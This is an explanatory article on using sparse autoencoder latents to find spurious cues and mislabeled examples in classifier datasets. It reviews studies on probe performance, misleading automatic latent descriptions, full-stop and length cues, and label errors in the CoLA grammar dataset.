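# Sparse autoencoder features for detecting spurious correlations and mislabeled data without labels

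## What sparse autoencoders, spurious cues and label errors are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a large learned dictionary, and people can often name what a part responds to. Researchers developed SAEs to study how language models work. Some have since used them to look for accidental patterns in data that a classifier could exploit instead of learning the intended task, to pick out mislabeled examples, and to make a classifier ignore an unwanted pattern. Simpler tools exist for each of these jobs, and it is still unclear whether SAEs offer anything those tools lack.

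### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer computes a new list from the earlier ones. The list at a given layer and token is an activation vector, and each of its entries is a neuron. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the vector passed from layer to layer has 512 entries.

An SAE splits such a vector into pieces. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the split as

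x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation vector. Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of that direction in x. The vector b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the SAE does not account for. A latent is one dictionary entry, with its direction and its activation; much of the literature calls it a "feature". In an invented example, the vector for one word in a nurse's biography might be 4 times a "nursing" direction plus 2 times a "female pronoun" direction, plus b and the error.

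Marks and colleagues gave each of their SAEs for Pythia-70M 32,768 latents, 64 times the number of entries in the activation vector. On the vectors that run between layers, an average of only 54 to 108 latents were active at once, depending on the layer. The reconstruction error contained between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance, and a method that uses only latents misses anything in that error.

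The SAE computes the latent activations with one matrix multiplication, after which it sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts the matrix and the directions to make the following loss small, in the form that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The reconstruction x̂ is x without the error. The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The second grows with the total activation of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for that sparsity. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only the K largest activations. The loss uses no labels. Marks and colleagues trained on about 2 billion tokens of general text, and an SAE of this kind can be used on any dataset run through the same model.

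### Why not read the neurons

Many of the 512 neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, so they are hard to interpret directly. The usual explanation is superposition. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can store more concepts than that if their directions overlap, and the overlap causes little interference as long as few of the concepts occur together. An SAE is an attempt to recover these overlapping directions.

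Human raters find latents easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked people to score units from 0 to 100 for interpretability, and randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, while randomly chosen latents averaged 52.8. Among the units that most influenced a classifier of professions, neurons averaged 36.0 and latents 81.5. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this choice influenced the scores. Cunningham and colleagues, who used an automatic score, also found latents easier to interpret, though the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last.

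More recent work gives better results for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons measured neurons at the output of a model's feed-forward blocks, after a final matrix has mixed them. They measured neurons just before that matrix and used a better method for estimating each neuron's influence. About 200 neurons then accounted almost fully for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, which is as compact as an account in latents. A compact account isn't necessarily easy to interpret, but how interpretable neurons are is also disputed. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) takes up Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. The safest conclusion is that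 latents tend to be easier to interpret, and that comparisons should use the best available methods for neurons.

### Probes and AUC

A probe is a small classifier, usually logistic regression, that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a label. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An SAE probe takes the SAE's latent activations as input instead of the model's raw activations.

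Because an SAE has so many latents, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, fit the regression on only k of them. They average each latent's activation over the positive training examples and over the negative ones, and keep the k latents with the largest difference. They mostly set k to 16 or 128. With k = 1, the probe is a single latent, which a person can look up and read. This method uses labels both to choose the latents and to fit the regression.

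A text also yields one activation vector per token, so every probe needs a rule for combining them. Kantamneni and colleagues use only the last token, while Marks and colleagues average over all tokens. The rule affects what a probe can detect, because a quirk in how texts end stands out at the last token but nearly vanishes in an average over a long passage.

The usual measure of a probe is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three positive examples the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative examples 0.6 and 0.2. The positive example scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", which makes it convenient for comparing very different probes.

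### Automatic descriptions

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to interpret by hand, so language models write the descriptions. In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues follow, a language model receives passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they share. It then uses only that description to predict the latent's activation on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. One latent, described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, had a description score of 0.55. Another, described as responding to actions performed by a subject or object, had a score of −0.11, so its description failed to predict when it was active.

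A latent's automatic description can be wrong even when the latent itself is good. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated places in Italy from other places with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone skimming the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. They scored each latent's description by whether a language model could use it to tell which of 100 passages activated the latent. In one common SAE design, the restricted version averaged 0.88 and the fully trained version 0.90. A readable latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a concept the model uses in its computation. This matters more for editing a classifier through its latents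 than for inspecting a dataset, because inspection only requires the description to be true of the texts, which can be checked directly.

### Spurious cues and wrong labels

A spurious cue is a property of the inputs that predicts the label in one dataset but is irrelevant to the intended task. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives the statistical part of this definition, in which an attribute A correlates with a label Y when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Legitimate cues also meet this condition. For example, the word "patients" changes the probability that a biography belongs to a nurse. Identifying a cue as spurious therefore also requires someone to decide what the intended task is.

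*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to avoid that decision. It counts a factor as spurious if it is independent of the task across the model's pretraining text. This definition probably excludes gender as a cue to profession, which is a standard example in the field, because ordinary text already associates nurses with women.

A classifier does not necessarily use every cue in its training data. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. Ravuru and Srivastava test whether a classifier uses such a pattern by editing it out of a text while keeping the meaning, then checking whether the prediction changes. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same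 MNLI data and found that BERT relied on several patterns associated with contradiction, while RoBERTa relied on none of them.

A mislabelled example is one whose recorded task label is wrong by a stated standard. The standard has to be stated because there is often no final authority on the correct label. For a dataset of sentences marked grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues used the majority vote of three language models, while the dataset's creators had earlier used native speakers' votes.

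Spurious cues and label errors can occur separately or together. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a dataset of human and machine-written texts in which the machine's texts more often end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Every label could be right, and a classifier that looked only at the last character would still do well by using a spurious cue. Relabelling would not help. The remedy is to use texts whose endings don't predict whether a human or a machine wrote them. In the grammar dataset, by contrast, a bad sentence marked as good is an error whether or not any cue exists, and correcting the label fixes it. An annotator who marked every long sentence as ungrammatical would cause both faults, since some labels would be wrong and length would become a spurious cue.

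### Four meanings of "without labels"

Claims that a method works "without labels" can refer to four different things.

Task labels are the annotations a classifier is trained to predict, such as "nurse" or "professor". Cue labels record whether an example contains the cue, such as the gender of the person in the biography. Disambiguating data are labelled examples in which the cue suggests a different task label from the intended property, such as biographies of male nurses and female professors. Clean relabelling gives examples that already have task labels a second, more trusted set.

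Cue labels are easy to confuse with disambiguating data. If every nurse in a dataset is a woman and every professor is a man, gender labels add no information because they match the profession labels exactly. Adding a few examples of male nurses would help a classifier even if nobody had recorded their gender.

Two of the procedures in the table below use ablation, which means setting a latent to zero or to its mean so that later computation cannot use it. A person can choose the latents by reading them, as in SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues, or the latents can be selected by a score for how strongly they track the cue. The score-based version is a standard test of SAE quality. As *Aligned Training* (2026) describes it, the tester trains a profession classifier on data where gender and profession correlate, sets the gender latents to zero, and measures accuracy on a balanced set.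 According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a high score means that the SAE had gathered the cue into a few removable latents.

| Procedure | Task labels | Cue labels | Disambiguating data | Clean relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading latents to find a cue | Yes, to rank the latents | No | No | No |
| Flagging wrong labels | Yes, errors included | No | No | Only to check the flags |
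| Comparing text collections | No, only which collection a text belongs to | No | No | No |
| Ablating by human judgement | Yes | No | Only to test the result | No |
| Ablating by cue score | Yes | Yes | Yes, if cue and label coincide | No |

Most of the best-known results use task labels but usually do without cue labels, disambiguating data or both. Only the comparison of collections comes close to using no labels, and even there somebody has to check the findings. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a toolkit for this kind of analysis, uses a language model to read 1,000 sampled texts and mark which latent descriptions fit each one. The last row of the table is the most demanding. Where all the nurses are women, a latent for hospital words tracks "woman" exactly as well as it tracks "nurse", so a cue score can separate the two only with examples that break the pattern.

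### Finding a cue and removing one

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the disagreement over SAEs comes largely from mixing two kinds of task. In one, the concept is an input that somebody names, and the method has to detect it or act on it. In the other, the concept is an output, and the method has to find which of very many concepts answers a question. An output concept is "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher could not have named it in advance, and it may turn out to be something as familiar as surprise in a news headline.

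The fair comparison for an SAE depends on whether somebody can already name the cue. If so, the SAE competes with ordinary probes, prompting and every established method for making a classifier ignore a given attribute. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs lose at detection because the reconstruction contains less information than the activation it approximates, so a probe on the raw activation can use more information. Most of those methods cannot be used for a cue that nobody has thought of, so the SAE is then compared with other ways of producing a list of candidates, such as word counts, topic models, or a language model that reads samples and proposes patterns.

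Errors in a latent also matter less in discovery than in a probe, where they directly affect the predictions. Once a latent has led a researcher to suspect that final full stops are a problem, a line of code can count them all, even if the latent missed half.

Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are especially strong at discovery, but that comparison depends on how well other discovery tools do when tried seriously. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose tests on 113 datasets supply much of the negative evidence on detection, found that ordinary probes could also expose the full stops and the incorrect grammar labels. In SHIFT, a person discovers the cue by reading latents, then removes it by ablating them. A researcher could find the cue with an SAE and remove it some other way, so each step needs its own baseline.

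## Reading latents to find a spurious cue in a labelled dataset

A researcher can use an SAE to make a short list of properties that differ between the two classes of a labelled dataset, which may include a spurious cue. The researcher runs every text through the language model and the SAE, ranks the latents by how differently they respond to the two classes, and reads texts that activate the top latents. The researcher then guesses from those texts what property each latent responds to, and checks the guess by counting that property in the raw text.

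### Ranking, reading and counting

The ranking uses the difference in average activation that also selects the latents for an SAE probe. Let T₁ be the n₁ training texts with label 1 and T₀ the n₀ texts with label 0, and let xⱼ be the activation vector for text j. The score of latent i is

Dᵢ = | (1/n₁) Σ_{j∈T₁} fᵢ(xⱼ) − (1/n₀) Σ_{j∈T₀} fᵢ(xⱼ) |

Because the score is an absolute value, a latent can rank high whichever class has the higher average activation. In an invented example, a latent that averages 3 on machine-written texts and 1 on human ones scores 2. Another latent activates at 10 on one machine-written text in twenty and at zero on everything else. It scores only 0.5, even though every text that activates it is machine-written. The ranking therefore favours common cues over rare ones. It also favours latents with large activations, because it does not adjust for scale.

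Kantamneni and colleagues add a second step to deal with scale. They take the 128 latents with the largest differences, fit a one-latent probe on each, and generate a description for the latent that predicts the label best. This step doesn't help with rare cues. The second latent in the example would have an AUC of only 0.525, because it gives 95 per cent of the machine-written texts the same value as the human ones.

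Neuronpedia, a public website, has pages for the latents of SAEs that other people have released. Each page gives automatic descriptions of the latent and the words that its direction makes more likely to come next. These pages draw on general text, but a latent can be active in a particular dataset for a reason that general text wouldn't suggest, so it also helps to read examples from the dataset.

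Counting takes the SAE out of the argument. For a property that a text either has or lacks, the count converts directly into an AUC. If a share p₁ of the positive texts has the property and a share p₀ of the negative texts, and ties count as half, then

AUC = ½ + (p₁ − p₀)/2

A property present in 80 per cent of one class and 30 per cent of the other gives an AUC of 0.75. If the latent's AUC is much higher than the one calculated from the property's counts, the latent must be responding to something else too, so the guess about what it detects is incomplete or wrong.

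### Academic formatting in synthetic prompts

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave an early example in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024). They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the note as they would a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

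Their training prompts were synthetic. They fitted a logistic regression on latent activations, picked out the latents that mattered most in it, and looked at the prompts on which those latents were active. Choosing latents by weight differs slightly from choosing them by mean difference, because a large weight shows that the classifier relies on the latent, not just that the latent's mean activation differs between the classes. But when two latents carry nearly the same information, a regression that penalises large weights may give one of them almost no weight, and a reader who looks only at the top latents will then miss it.

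One latent with a large weight towards "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active on 10 to 15 per cent of the prompts, and a strong majority of those were harmless. The data did contain this correlation, but asking for a particular format has little to do with whether the content is dangerous.

The team then set the latent to zero and retrained the classifier. Scores fell on most of the test sets, though not on two of the synthetic ones, and the effect on a set named "human" was neutral. The scores probably fell because several test sets shared the cue with the training set, so the classifier lost a shortcut that had also worked in testing, rather than because the latent tracked something relevant to the task. A test set produced in the same way as the training data can't reveal a cue that both contain, which is one reason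 to read latents. The team also showed that somebody who knew about the cue could fool the classifier, including a version trained on raw activations without an SAE.

The note is weaker evidence that an SAE was needed. For comparison, Bricken and colleagues read the examples that activated the most heavily weighted individual entries of the raw activation vector, and the cue they found that way had much less influence on the classifiers. But single entries are a poor baseline, since a probe spreads its information over thousands of them. Bricken and colleagues also argued that latents are preferable because word counts miss high-level abstractions and neurons are less specific, but they didn't search the same prompts using word counts or neurons.

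### The 113-dataset study

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs against stronger baselines and on many more tasks. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, on subjects including the sex of historical figures, spam, grammar, news topics and programming languages. Some tasks were deliberately hard, such as telling from a headline whether a story had appeared on the front page. The texts were 5 to 1,024 tokens long. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for it.

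The main baseline was logistic regression on the raw activations. The team also tried four other classifiers: logistic regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. All of these classifiers and the SAE probes used activations from layer 20 at the last token of each text.

To measure what SAEs added, the team imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data. They recorded the test AUC of that choice first with only the baselines available, and then with SAE probes added to the options. The difference between the two is the benefit of having SAEs:

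ΔAUC = AUC_test(best of baselines and SAE probes) − AUC_test(best of baselines)

In both cases, "best" means best on the validation data. A researcher who trains many SAE probes and reports whichever scores highest on the test set will tend to pick a winner by luck and overstate its accuracy.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly when SAE probes were among the options. SAE probes gave no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and none over logistic regression when the labels had artificial noise. On eight datasets with altered test texts, logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe. The main results for balanced, scarce, imbalanced and noisy data also held on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a different collection of SAEs.

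Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for latents in some of their tests. The disagreement may be partly because they combined tokens by taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat a last-token baseline 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for last-token SAE probes. They then gave the baseline a learned rule for weighting tokens, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

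The researchers used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there. A commenter on their follow-up post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, pointed out that some concepts may take up only a few latents at one layer and be scattered over many at another. An ordinary probe can combine scattered traces more easily than a probe restricted to a few latents. A reply accepted that this somewhat favours ordinary probes but doubted that it made a big difference. The tasks are now available as a software package, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, which can test other SAEs and layers.

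For dataset inspection, the scores matter less than what the best latents turned out to be.

### Full stops in human and machine text

The dataset contained texts written by humans and by ChatGPT-3.5. Latent 105150, in an SAE with about 131,000 latents, separated the two classes with an AUC of about 0.82. It might have tracked a substantial difference, such as a bland style or frequent use of certain phrases.

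The researchers checked which tokens activated the latent and found mainly full stops and other punctuation, although its automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements". Somebody who read only the description might have looked for more numbers in the machine's texts. Since the probes used only the last token, the punctuation suggested that the human and machine texts ended differently. The researchers tabulated the final token of every text and confirmed that the machine's texts ended more often with full stops and the human ones with spaces.

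This finding doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the latent. If the latent only detected a final full stop, the AUC formula implies that the share of texts ending in one would have to differ by about 63 percentage points between the classes to produce its AUC of 0.816. If the difference were smaller, some of the score would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from other final punctuation or from how strongly the latent is active on different full stops.

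Neuronpedia's page for the latent also has a correct description, "punctuation marks in the text", written by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4o that wrote the wrong one. The page also lists words that the latent's direction makes more likely to come next, which are evidence independent of either description. They include "The", "If", "It" and "However", which often begin a sentence, so they fit a latent that is active where a sentence has just ended.

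Filtering latents by description can therefore remove the cue a researcher needs. In the toolkit from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a language model filters the descriptions before the search for correlated latents. It keeps those about a specific concept, topic, object or style and discards those about generic formatting, grammar or common words. This is a sensible way to reduce clutter when studying a collection's subject matter, but it would probably discard the correct description of latent 105150 and keep the incorrect one.

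### Text length and other suspicious latents

A similar problem affected latent 106376, whose description refers to mathematical or programming notation. It reached AUCs of 0.990, 0.988 and 0.991 on three tasks about news topics, although such notation hardly distinguishes news stories. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the latent was separating the texts by length.

Near-perfect scores on all three tasks make it more likely that a difference between the positive and negative examples arose when somebody assembled the tasks, rather than from the news stories themselves. A probe with a single latent can only rank texts by activation. If each task had compared one topic with a balanced mixture of the others, the probe could have separated the topic with the highest activations and the one with the lowest, but not the third, which would have fallen in between.

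The same latent reached 1.000 on a dataset whose name ends in "isshort". If the task there is to tell short texts from long ones, length is the intended property, not a spurious cue. The latent behaves the same way in both cases, so you could not tell from the SAE alone which dataset has the spurious cue.

Several other top latents raise the same difficulty. The last column of the table gives the category in which the researchers placed each one.

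| Task | AUC of best latent | Automatic description, shortened | Researchers' category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the news story fake? | 0.968 | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | Clever |
| Is the text message spam? | 0.907 | Text messaging and SMS | Clever |
| Does the question concern a cause? | 0.947 | Questions, especially ones beginning with "Why?" | Potentially spurious |
| Does the question concern how long something lasts? | 0.876 | Questions about cost or quantity | Potentially spurious |
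| Did the headline appear under President Obama? | 0.782 | Strings of numbers, often mathematical | Potentially spurious |
| Did a machine write the text? | 0.816 | Statistical or numerical data | Potentially spurious |
| Is the news story on a given topic? (three tasks) | 0.988–0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation | Spurious, tracks length |

Some of these categories are debatable. "Why" is a good sign that a question is about a cause, and a classifier that relied on it would fail mainly on causal questions worded differently. The latent for conspiracy theories counts as clever, but a fake-news classifier that relied on it could flag an accurate report about a conspiracy theory. The Obama headlines need more investigation, because the description may be as wrong as the one for full stops.

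### What ordinary methods find

The researchers next asked whether they could have found the full stops without an SAE. They took the logistic regression they had trained on raw activations to tell human from machine texts, and applied it to more than 2.5 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The regression scores each token by taking a weighted sum of the entries in that token's activation vector. They averaged the scores for each distinct token, excluding tokens that occurred fewer than ten times, and looked at the highest averages.

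At least six of the top ten tokens on the list combined a full stop with a quotation mark, bracket or other symbol. The list needed some interpretation, since the first token was the special marker that opens every text and the third was the letter Q. But the punctuation gave good reason to check how the texts in the dataset ended.

Scoring ordinary tokens with the trained probe gives better evidence than the latent in one respect, because it shows what that particular probe responds to. The latent's AUC of 0.82 shows only that a cue is available in the data. But the researchers had already found the cue through the SAE when they tried this, so they knew what to look for. It is unclear whether they would have picked full stops out of the list otherwise.

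Marks, who led *Sparse Feature Circuits*, has argued that this baseline could itself count as an interpretability technique. On that view, its success is evidence against needing SAEs, but not against looking inside a model to find faults in data.

An even simpler check, a table of text lengths and final characters for each class, would have revealed both the length difference and the full stops without a language model. But many researchers never make such a table, and it covers only the properties that someone thought to include.

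A language model can also propose the properties. In Ravuru and Srivastava's method, it reads the training texts in small batches, without their labels, and suggests recurring surface patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task. For each pattern it writes a description, a short justification and code that returns true or false for any text. A pattern such as "the text ends in a full stop" is easy to express in this form, and the code does the counting, which someone who found the pattern through a latent would have to set up separately. The method is less suited to patterns that are easy to recognise but hard to put into a short rule. Academic formatting might be one, though much of it has a distinctive vocabulary that a simple rule could catch. The method also can't test patterns that the language model fails to suggest.

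### Several cues at once

Kantamneni and colleagues see one theoretical advantage for latents over the ordinary probe. A probe has a single direction, so its highest-scoring tokens reveal only the most important broad property. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* adds that the team's check of these tokens would probably miss a cue that was only the second or third most relevant. An SAE probe consists of separate latents, which a researcher can read one by one to find several cues of different strengths.

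An obvious response is to train more than one probe. Suppose w is the first probe's direction, scaled to length one. A researcher can remove everything along it from each activation,

x′ = x − (w · x) w

and train a second probe on what remains. If the first probe had found full stops, the second ought to find something new, and further rounds could continue the list.

This can fail, as a small invented case shows. Suppose that a dataset has two cues, full stops and length, and that the model represents them along perpendicular directions u and v. Machine texts are on average 4 units further along u than human texts and 3 units further along v. Within each class, the two cues vary independently and by the same amount. The best linear probe uses both cues in proportion to their usefulness, which gives w = 0.8u + 0.6v. Once w is gone, the only direction left among the two is 0.6u − 0.8v, and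 along it the classes differ by

0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0

The second probe can do no better than chance, because removing the first direction removed both cues. The researcher might then conclude that full stops were the only problem. In a real model the cues usually vary by different amounts and correlate with each other, so a second probe may find something, but it could easily be another mixture that a person may not be able to name.

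Changing the data works better than changing the activations. After finding the full-stop cue, a researcher can keep only the texts from both classes that end in a full stop and train the probe again. In the invented case, the difference along u then falls to zero while the difference along v is still 3, so the new probe points along v, the length direction. This method doesn't need an SAE, but the researcher has to identify the first cue correctly, have enough texts left over, and repeat the work for every further cue. If the first probe mixes several cues evenly, its top tokens may be too confusing for the researcher to identify any of them, in which case the process can't start.

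Latents therefore have an advantage over a single probe, and a smaller one over a series of probes on matched data. The smaller advantage depends on how cleanly the latents separate the cues. In the researchers' task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, four of the top eight latents had descriptions about rooms or places in a house, so the list was less informative than its length suggested. A useful experiment would plant several known cues in a dataset and count how many each method recovers in a fixed amount of working time.

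### Removing suspicious latents from a probe

If reading latents can identify spurious cues, dropping the suspicious latents should help a probe on new data where those cues no longer hold. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks where SAE probes had done poorly on altered test texts. One was the "living room" task, with the test sentences translated into French. In another, the probe had to identify politicians among historical figures. In the third, QNLI, it had to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

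For each task, the researchers took the eight latents with the largest mean differences and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each one. They then had OpenAI's o1 rank the descriptions by relevance to the task, telling it to rank latents lower if they looked spurious given how the test texts had been altered. They trained probes on the top-ranked latent, then the top two, and so on up to all eight. If some of the eight were spurious, a probe on fewer latents should have done better on the altered texts.

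Pruning from eight latents to one raised the AUC on two tasks, by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for QNLI. The paper is inconsistent about the politicians task. Its main text says that the AUC increases by 0.077 after pruning but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, which would make sense only if pruning had lowered the score. The appendix lists this task as the one where pruning failed, and the caption of the results figure also says that two datasets improved and one did not. "Increases" is almost certainly a mistake for "decreases".

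Even where pruning helped, it recovered little of the AUC lost on the altered texts. The top-ranked latent for "living room", number 122774, had an AUC of 0.999 on ordinary test sentences and 0.640 on the French ones. Full pruning left only this latent, so the probe with all eight must have scored about 0.62 on the French sentences. Pruning therefore raised the AUC by only about 0.02, after a drop of more than a third of a point. The researchers concluded that spurious latents were not the main reason for the failure.

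The ranking was also imperfect. The latent with the highest AUC on the French sentences, 0.648, was the one o1 had ranked last of the eight. It was a latent for scientific experiments and laboratory equipment, so the low ranking seems reasonable for a task about living rooms. The researchers suggest that the latent's description may need refinement, or that the translated test set has its own spurious cue, but they did not investigate which explanation is right.

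Marks considers it a fair test of interpretability to keep or drop latents based on human understanding and then measure performance on shifted data. This experiment comes close, but a language model chose the latents from one-line descriptions, after being told how the test texts would change. A person who read the examples might have chosen better. No choice among the eight latents could have helped much with the French sentences, though, because no single latent scored above 0.65 on them.

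The researchers traced the problem to the top latent, which was closer to a latent for the English words "living room" than for living rooms themselves. They had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation on each version. It was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it was not active at all on the French.

Neuronpedia's three descriptions of this latent, each from a different language model, correctly mention living rooms but not that the latent activates mainly on English text. The same page even suggests that it responds to other languages, because the words that the latent's direction makes more likely to come next include the German and Chinese for "living room". The direction is evidently connected with the concept in several languages. But because the latent activates mainly on English, a researcher who used this SAE to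 inspect a French dataset could miss a cue that the same latents would have revealed in an English one.

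## Using latents to find wrong labels

A latent can also help a researcher find examples with wrong labels. The researcher looks for a latent that tracks the intended task, such as one that is active mostly on spam, sorts the texts by its activation, and reads those with a high activation and the label "not spam". Some will be legitimate messages that resemble spam, and others will be mislabelled spam. The activation alone can't separate the two, so a person or another trusted judge has to check each text.

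Latents should help find wrong labels mainly because SAE training uses no labels. A classifier trained on wrong labels can learn to reproduce them. With an SAE, the labels only affect which latent the researcher chooses, and a few wrong labels are unlikely to change that choice.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) had already tried something similar with ordinary neurons. It sorted the photographs in each class of ImageNet, a large image collection, by how strongly they showed a cue that often accompanies the class. Such a cue usually helps a classifier, but in some classes accuracy was lower on the photographs that showed it most strongly. Some of those photographs had the wrong label, often because another object, such as a car or a spider, was more prominent than the labelled one. Of the spurious cues the method found, 63.8 per cent were a defining feature of some other class, which explains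 how one photograph could fit two labels.

### The CoLA grammar labels

The best-known case of finding wrong labels with an SAE involves CoLA, the dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the 113-dataset study. Linguists wrote many of its sentences to show where a rule of English holds or fails.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent 369585, in an SAE with about a million latents, separated CoLA's two classes with an AUC of 0.76 and seemed to be active on ungrammatical text. They then read the sentences labeled grammatical in CoLA on which the latent was most active. The top five included "An example of these substances be tobacco" and "He will can go", both clearly ungrammatical. The first write-up of the work, a blog post by Subhash and Josh, gives more examples, such as "Our love their".

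The other three of the top five are less convincing. "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" is unusual but correct, since English speakers can move the verb phrase to the front for emphasis. A sentence about Aphrodite freeing the animals uses the same construction, and its only obvious fault is a missing full stop. "I don't remember what all I said?" puts a question mark on a statement, but "what all" is normal in some dialects. The blog post's list also includes "This hat I believe that he was wearing", another rare but acceptable word order. The latent may therefore respond partly to unusual constructions, which are common in a dataset built from linguists' examples.

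Low activation is even weaker evidence of a label error. Subhash and Josh also listed random sentences that CoLA marks as ungrammatical but the latent would classify as grammatical. "Any lion is generally majestic" looks grammatical, but "The bear sniff" and "Brown equipped a camera at Jones" do not. A latent that detects only some kinds of bad grammar won't activate on the others, so low activation doesn't show that a sentence is grammatical.

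To check the labels more widely, the researchers gave 1,000 random CoLA sentences to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B, and took the majority vote as the clean label. This differed from the recorded label for 25 per cent of the sentences. CoLA's creators had earlier run a similar check with five doctoral students in linguistics, whose majority vote differed from 13 per cent of the labels.

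The wording of the prompt may explain part of the gap. It asked about grammar and punctuation, and told the models to answer "yes" only if a sentence had no errors, not even a missing full stop after a statement. Subhash and Josh report that the results were sensitive to the prompt. When they asked only about acceptability, the models accepted sentences without full stops, which the two counted as a basic mistake. But CoLA's labels are about grammar, so the models were right to accept those sentences by CoLA's standard. Under the stricter prompt, the label of any well-formed sentence with a punctuation error becomes disputed.

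Punctuation can't explain every dispute. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the vote also went against the sentences in their list, including the one about Gilgamesh, which is punctuated correctly. The judges seem to have shared the latent's bias against rare constructions, which is not surprising since both come from language models trained on ordinary text. The 25 per cent therefore measures how often two standards differ. Some of those differences are errors in CoLA, but nobody has counted how many.

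The researchers first noticed the errors through the latent, but later found that they could have used logistic regression on the raw activations. From the sentences labeled grammatical, they listed those with the highest predicted probability of being ungrammatical. The top five included the tobacco sentence, "In front of them happen" and "Susan hopes herself to sleep". All five are bad English, so this list is, if anything, cleaner than the latent's.

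They also trained three classifiers on CoLA's recorded labels: logistic regression, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and latent 369585 alone. They then scored each one against the judges' votes on held-out sentences. All three matched the votes about as often as the recorded labels did. On the disputed sentences alone, however, the latent did best, the SAE probe came second, and logistic regression was well behind. Subhash and Josh had taken this as evidence that a single latent can't overfit to wrong labels.

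### What accuracy on disputed labels can show

The result on disputed sentences sounds impressive, but it is hard to interpret without the result on the rest. Let a be a classifier's accuracy on the 75 per cent of sentences where the judges and CoLA agree, and b its accuracy on the 25 per cent where they don't, both measured against the judges' votes. Then

overall accuracy = 0.75a + 0.25b

A classifier that copied CoLA's labels exactly would have a = 1 and b = 0, for an overall accuracy of 0.75. A second classifier could have the same overall accuracy but get 60 per cent of the disputed sentences right. Its accuracy on the undisputed ones would then satisfy 0.75a = 0.75 − 0.15, so a = 0.8. In every 100 sentences, it would get 15 more right than the first where CoLA is wrong by the judges' standard, and 15 fewer where CoLA is right.

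There are only two labels, so a classifier agrees with the judges on a disputed sentence exactly when it contradicts CoLA. Anything that makes a classifier contradict CoLA more often, including inaccuracy, therefore tends to raise b. Random guessing would match the judges on half of the disputed sentences, while a perfect copy of CoLA's labels would match them on none.

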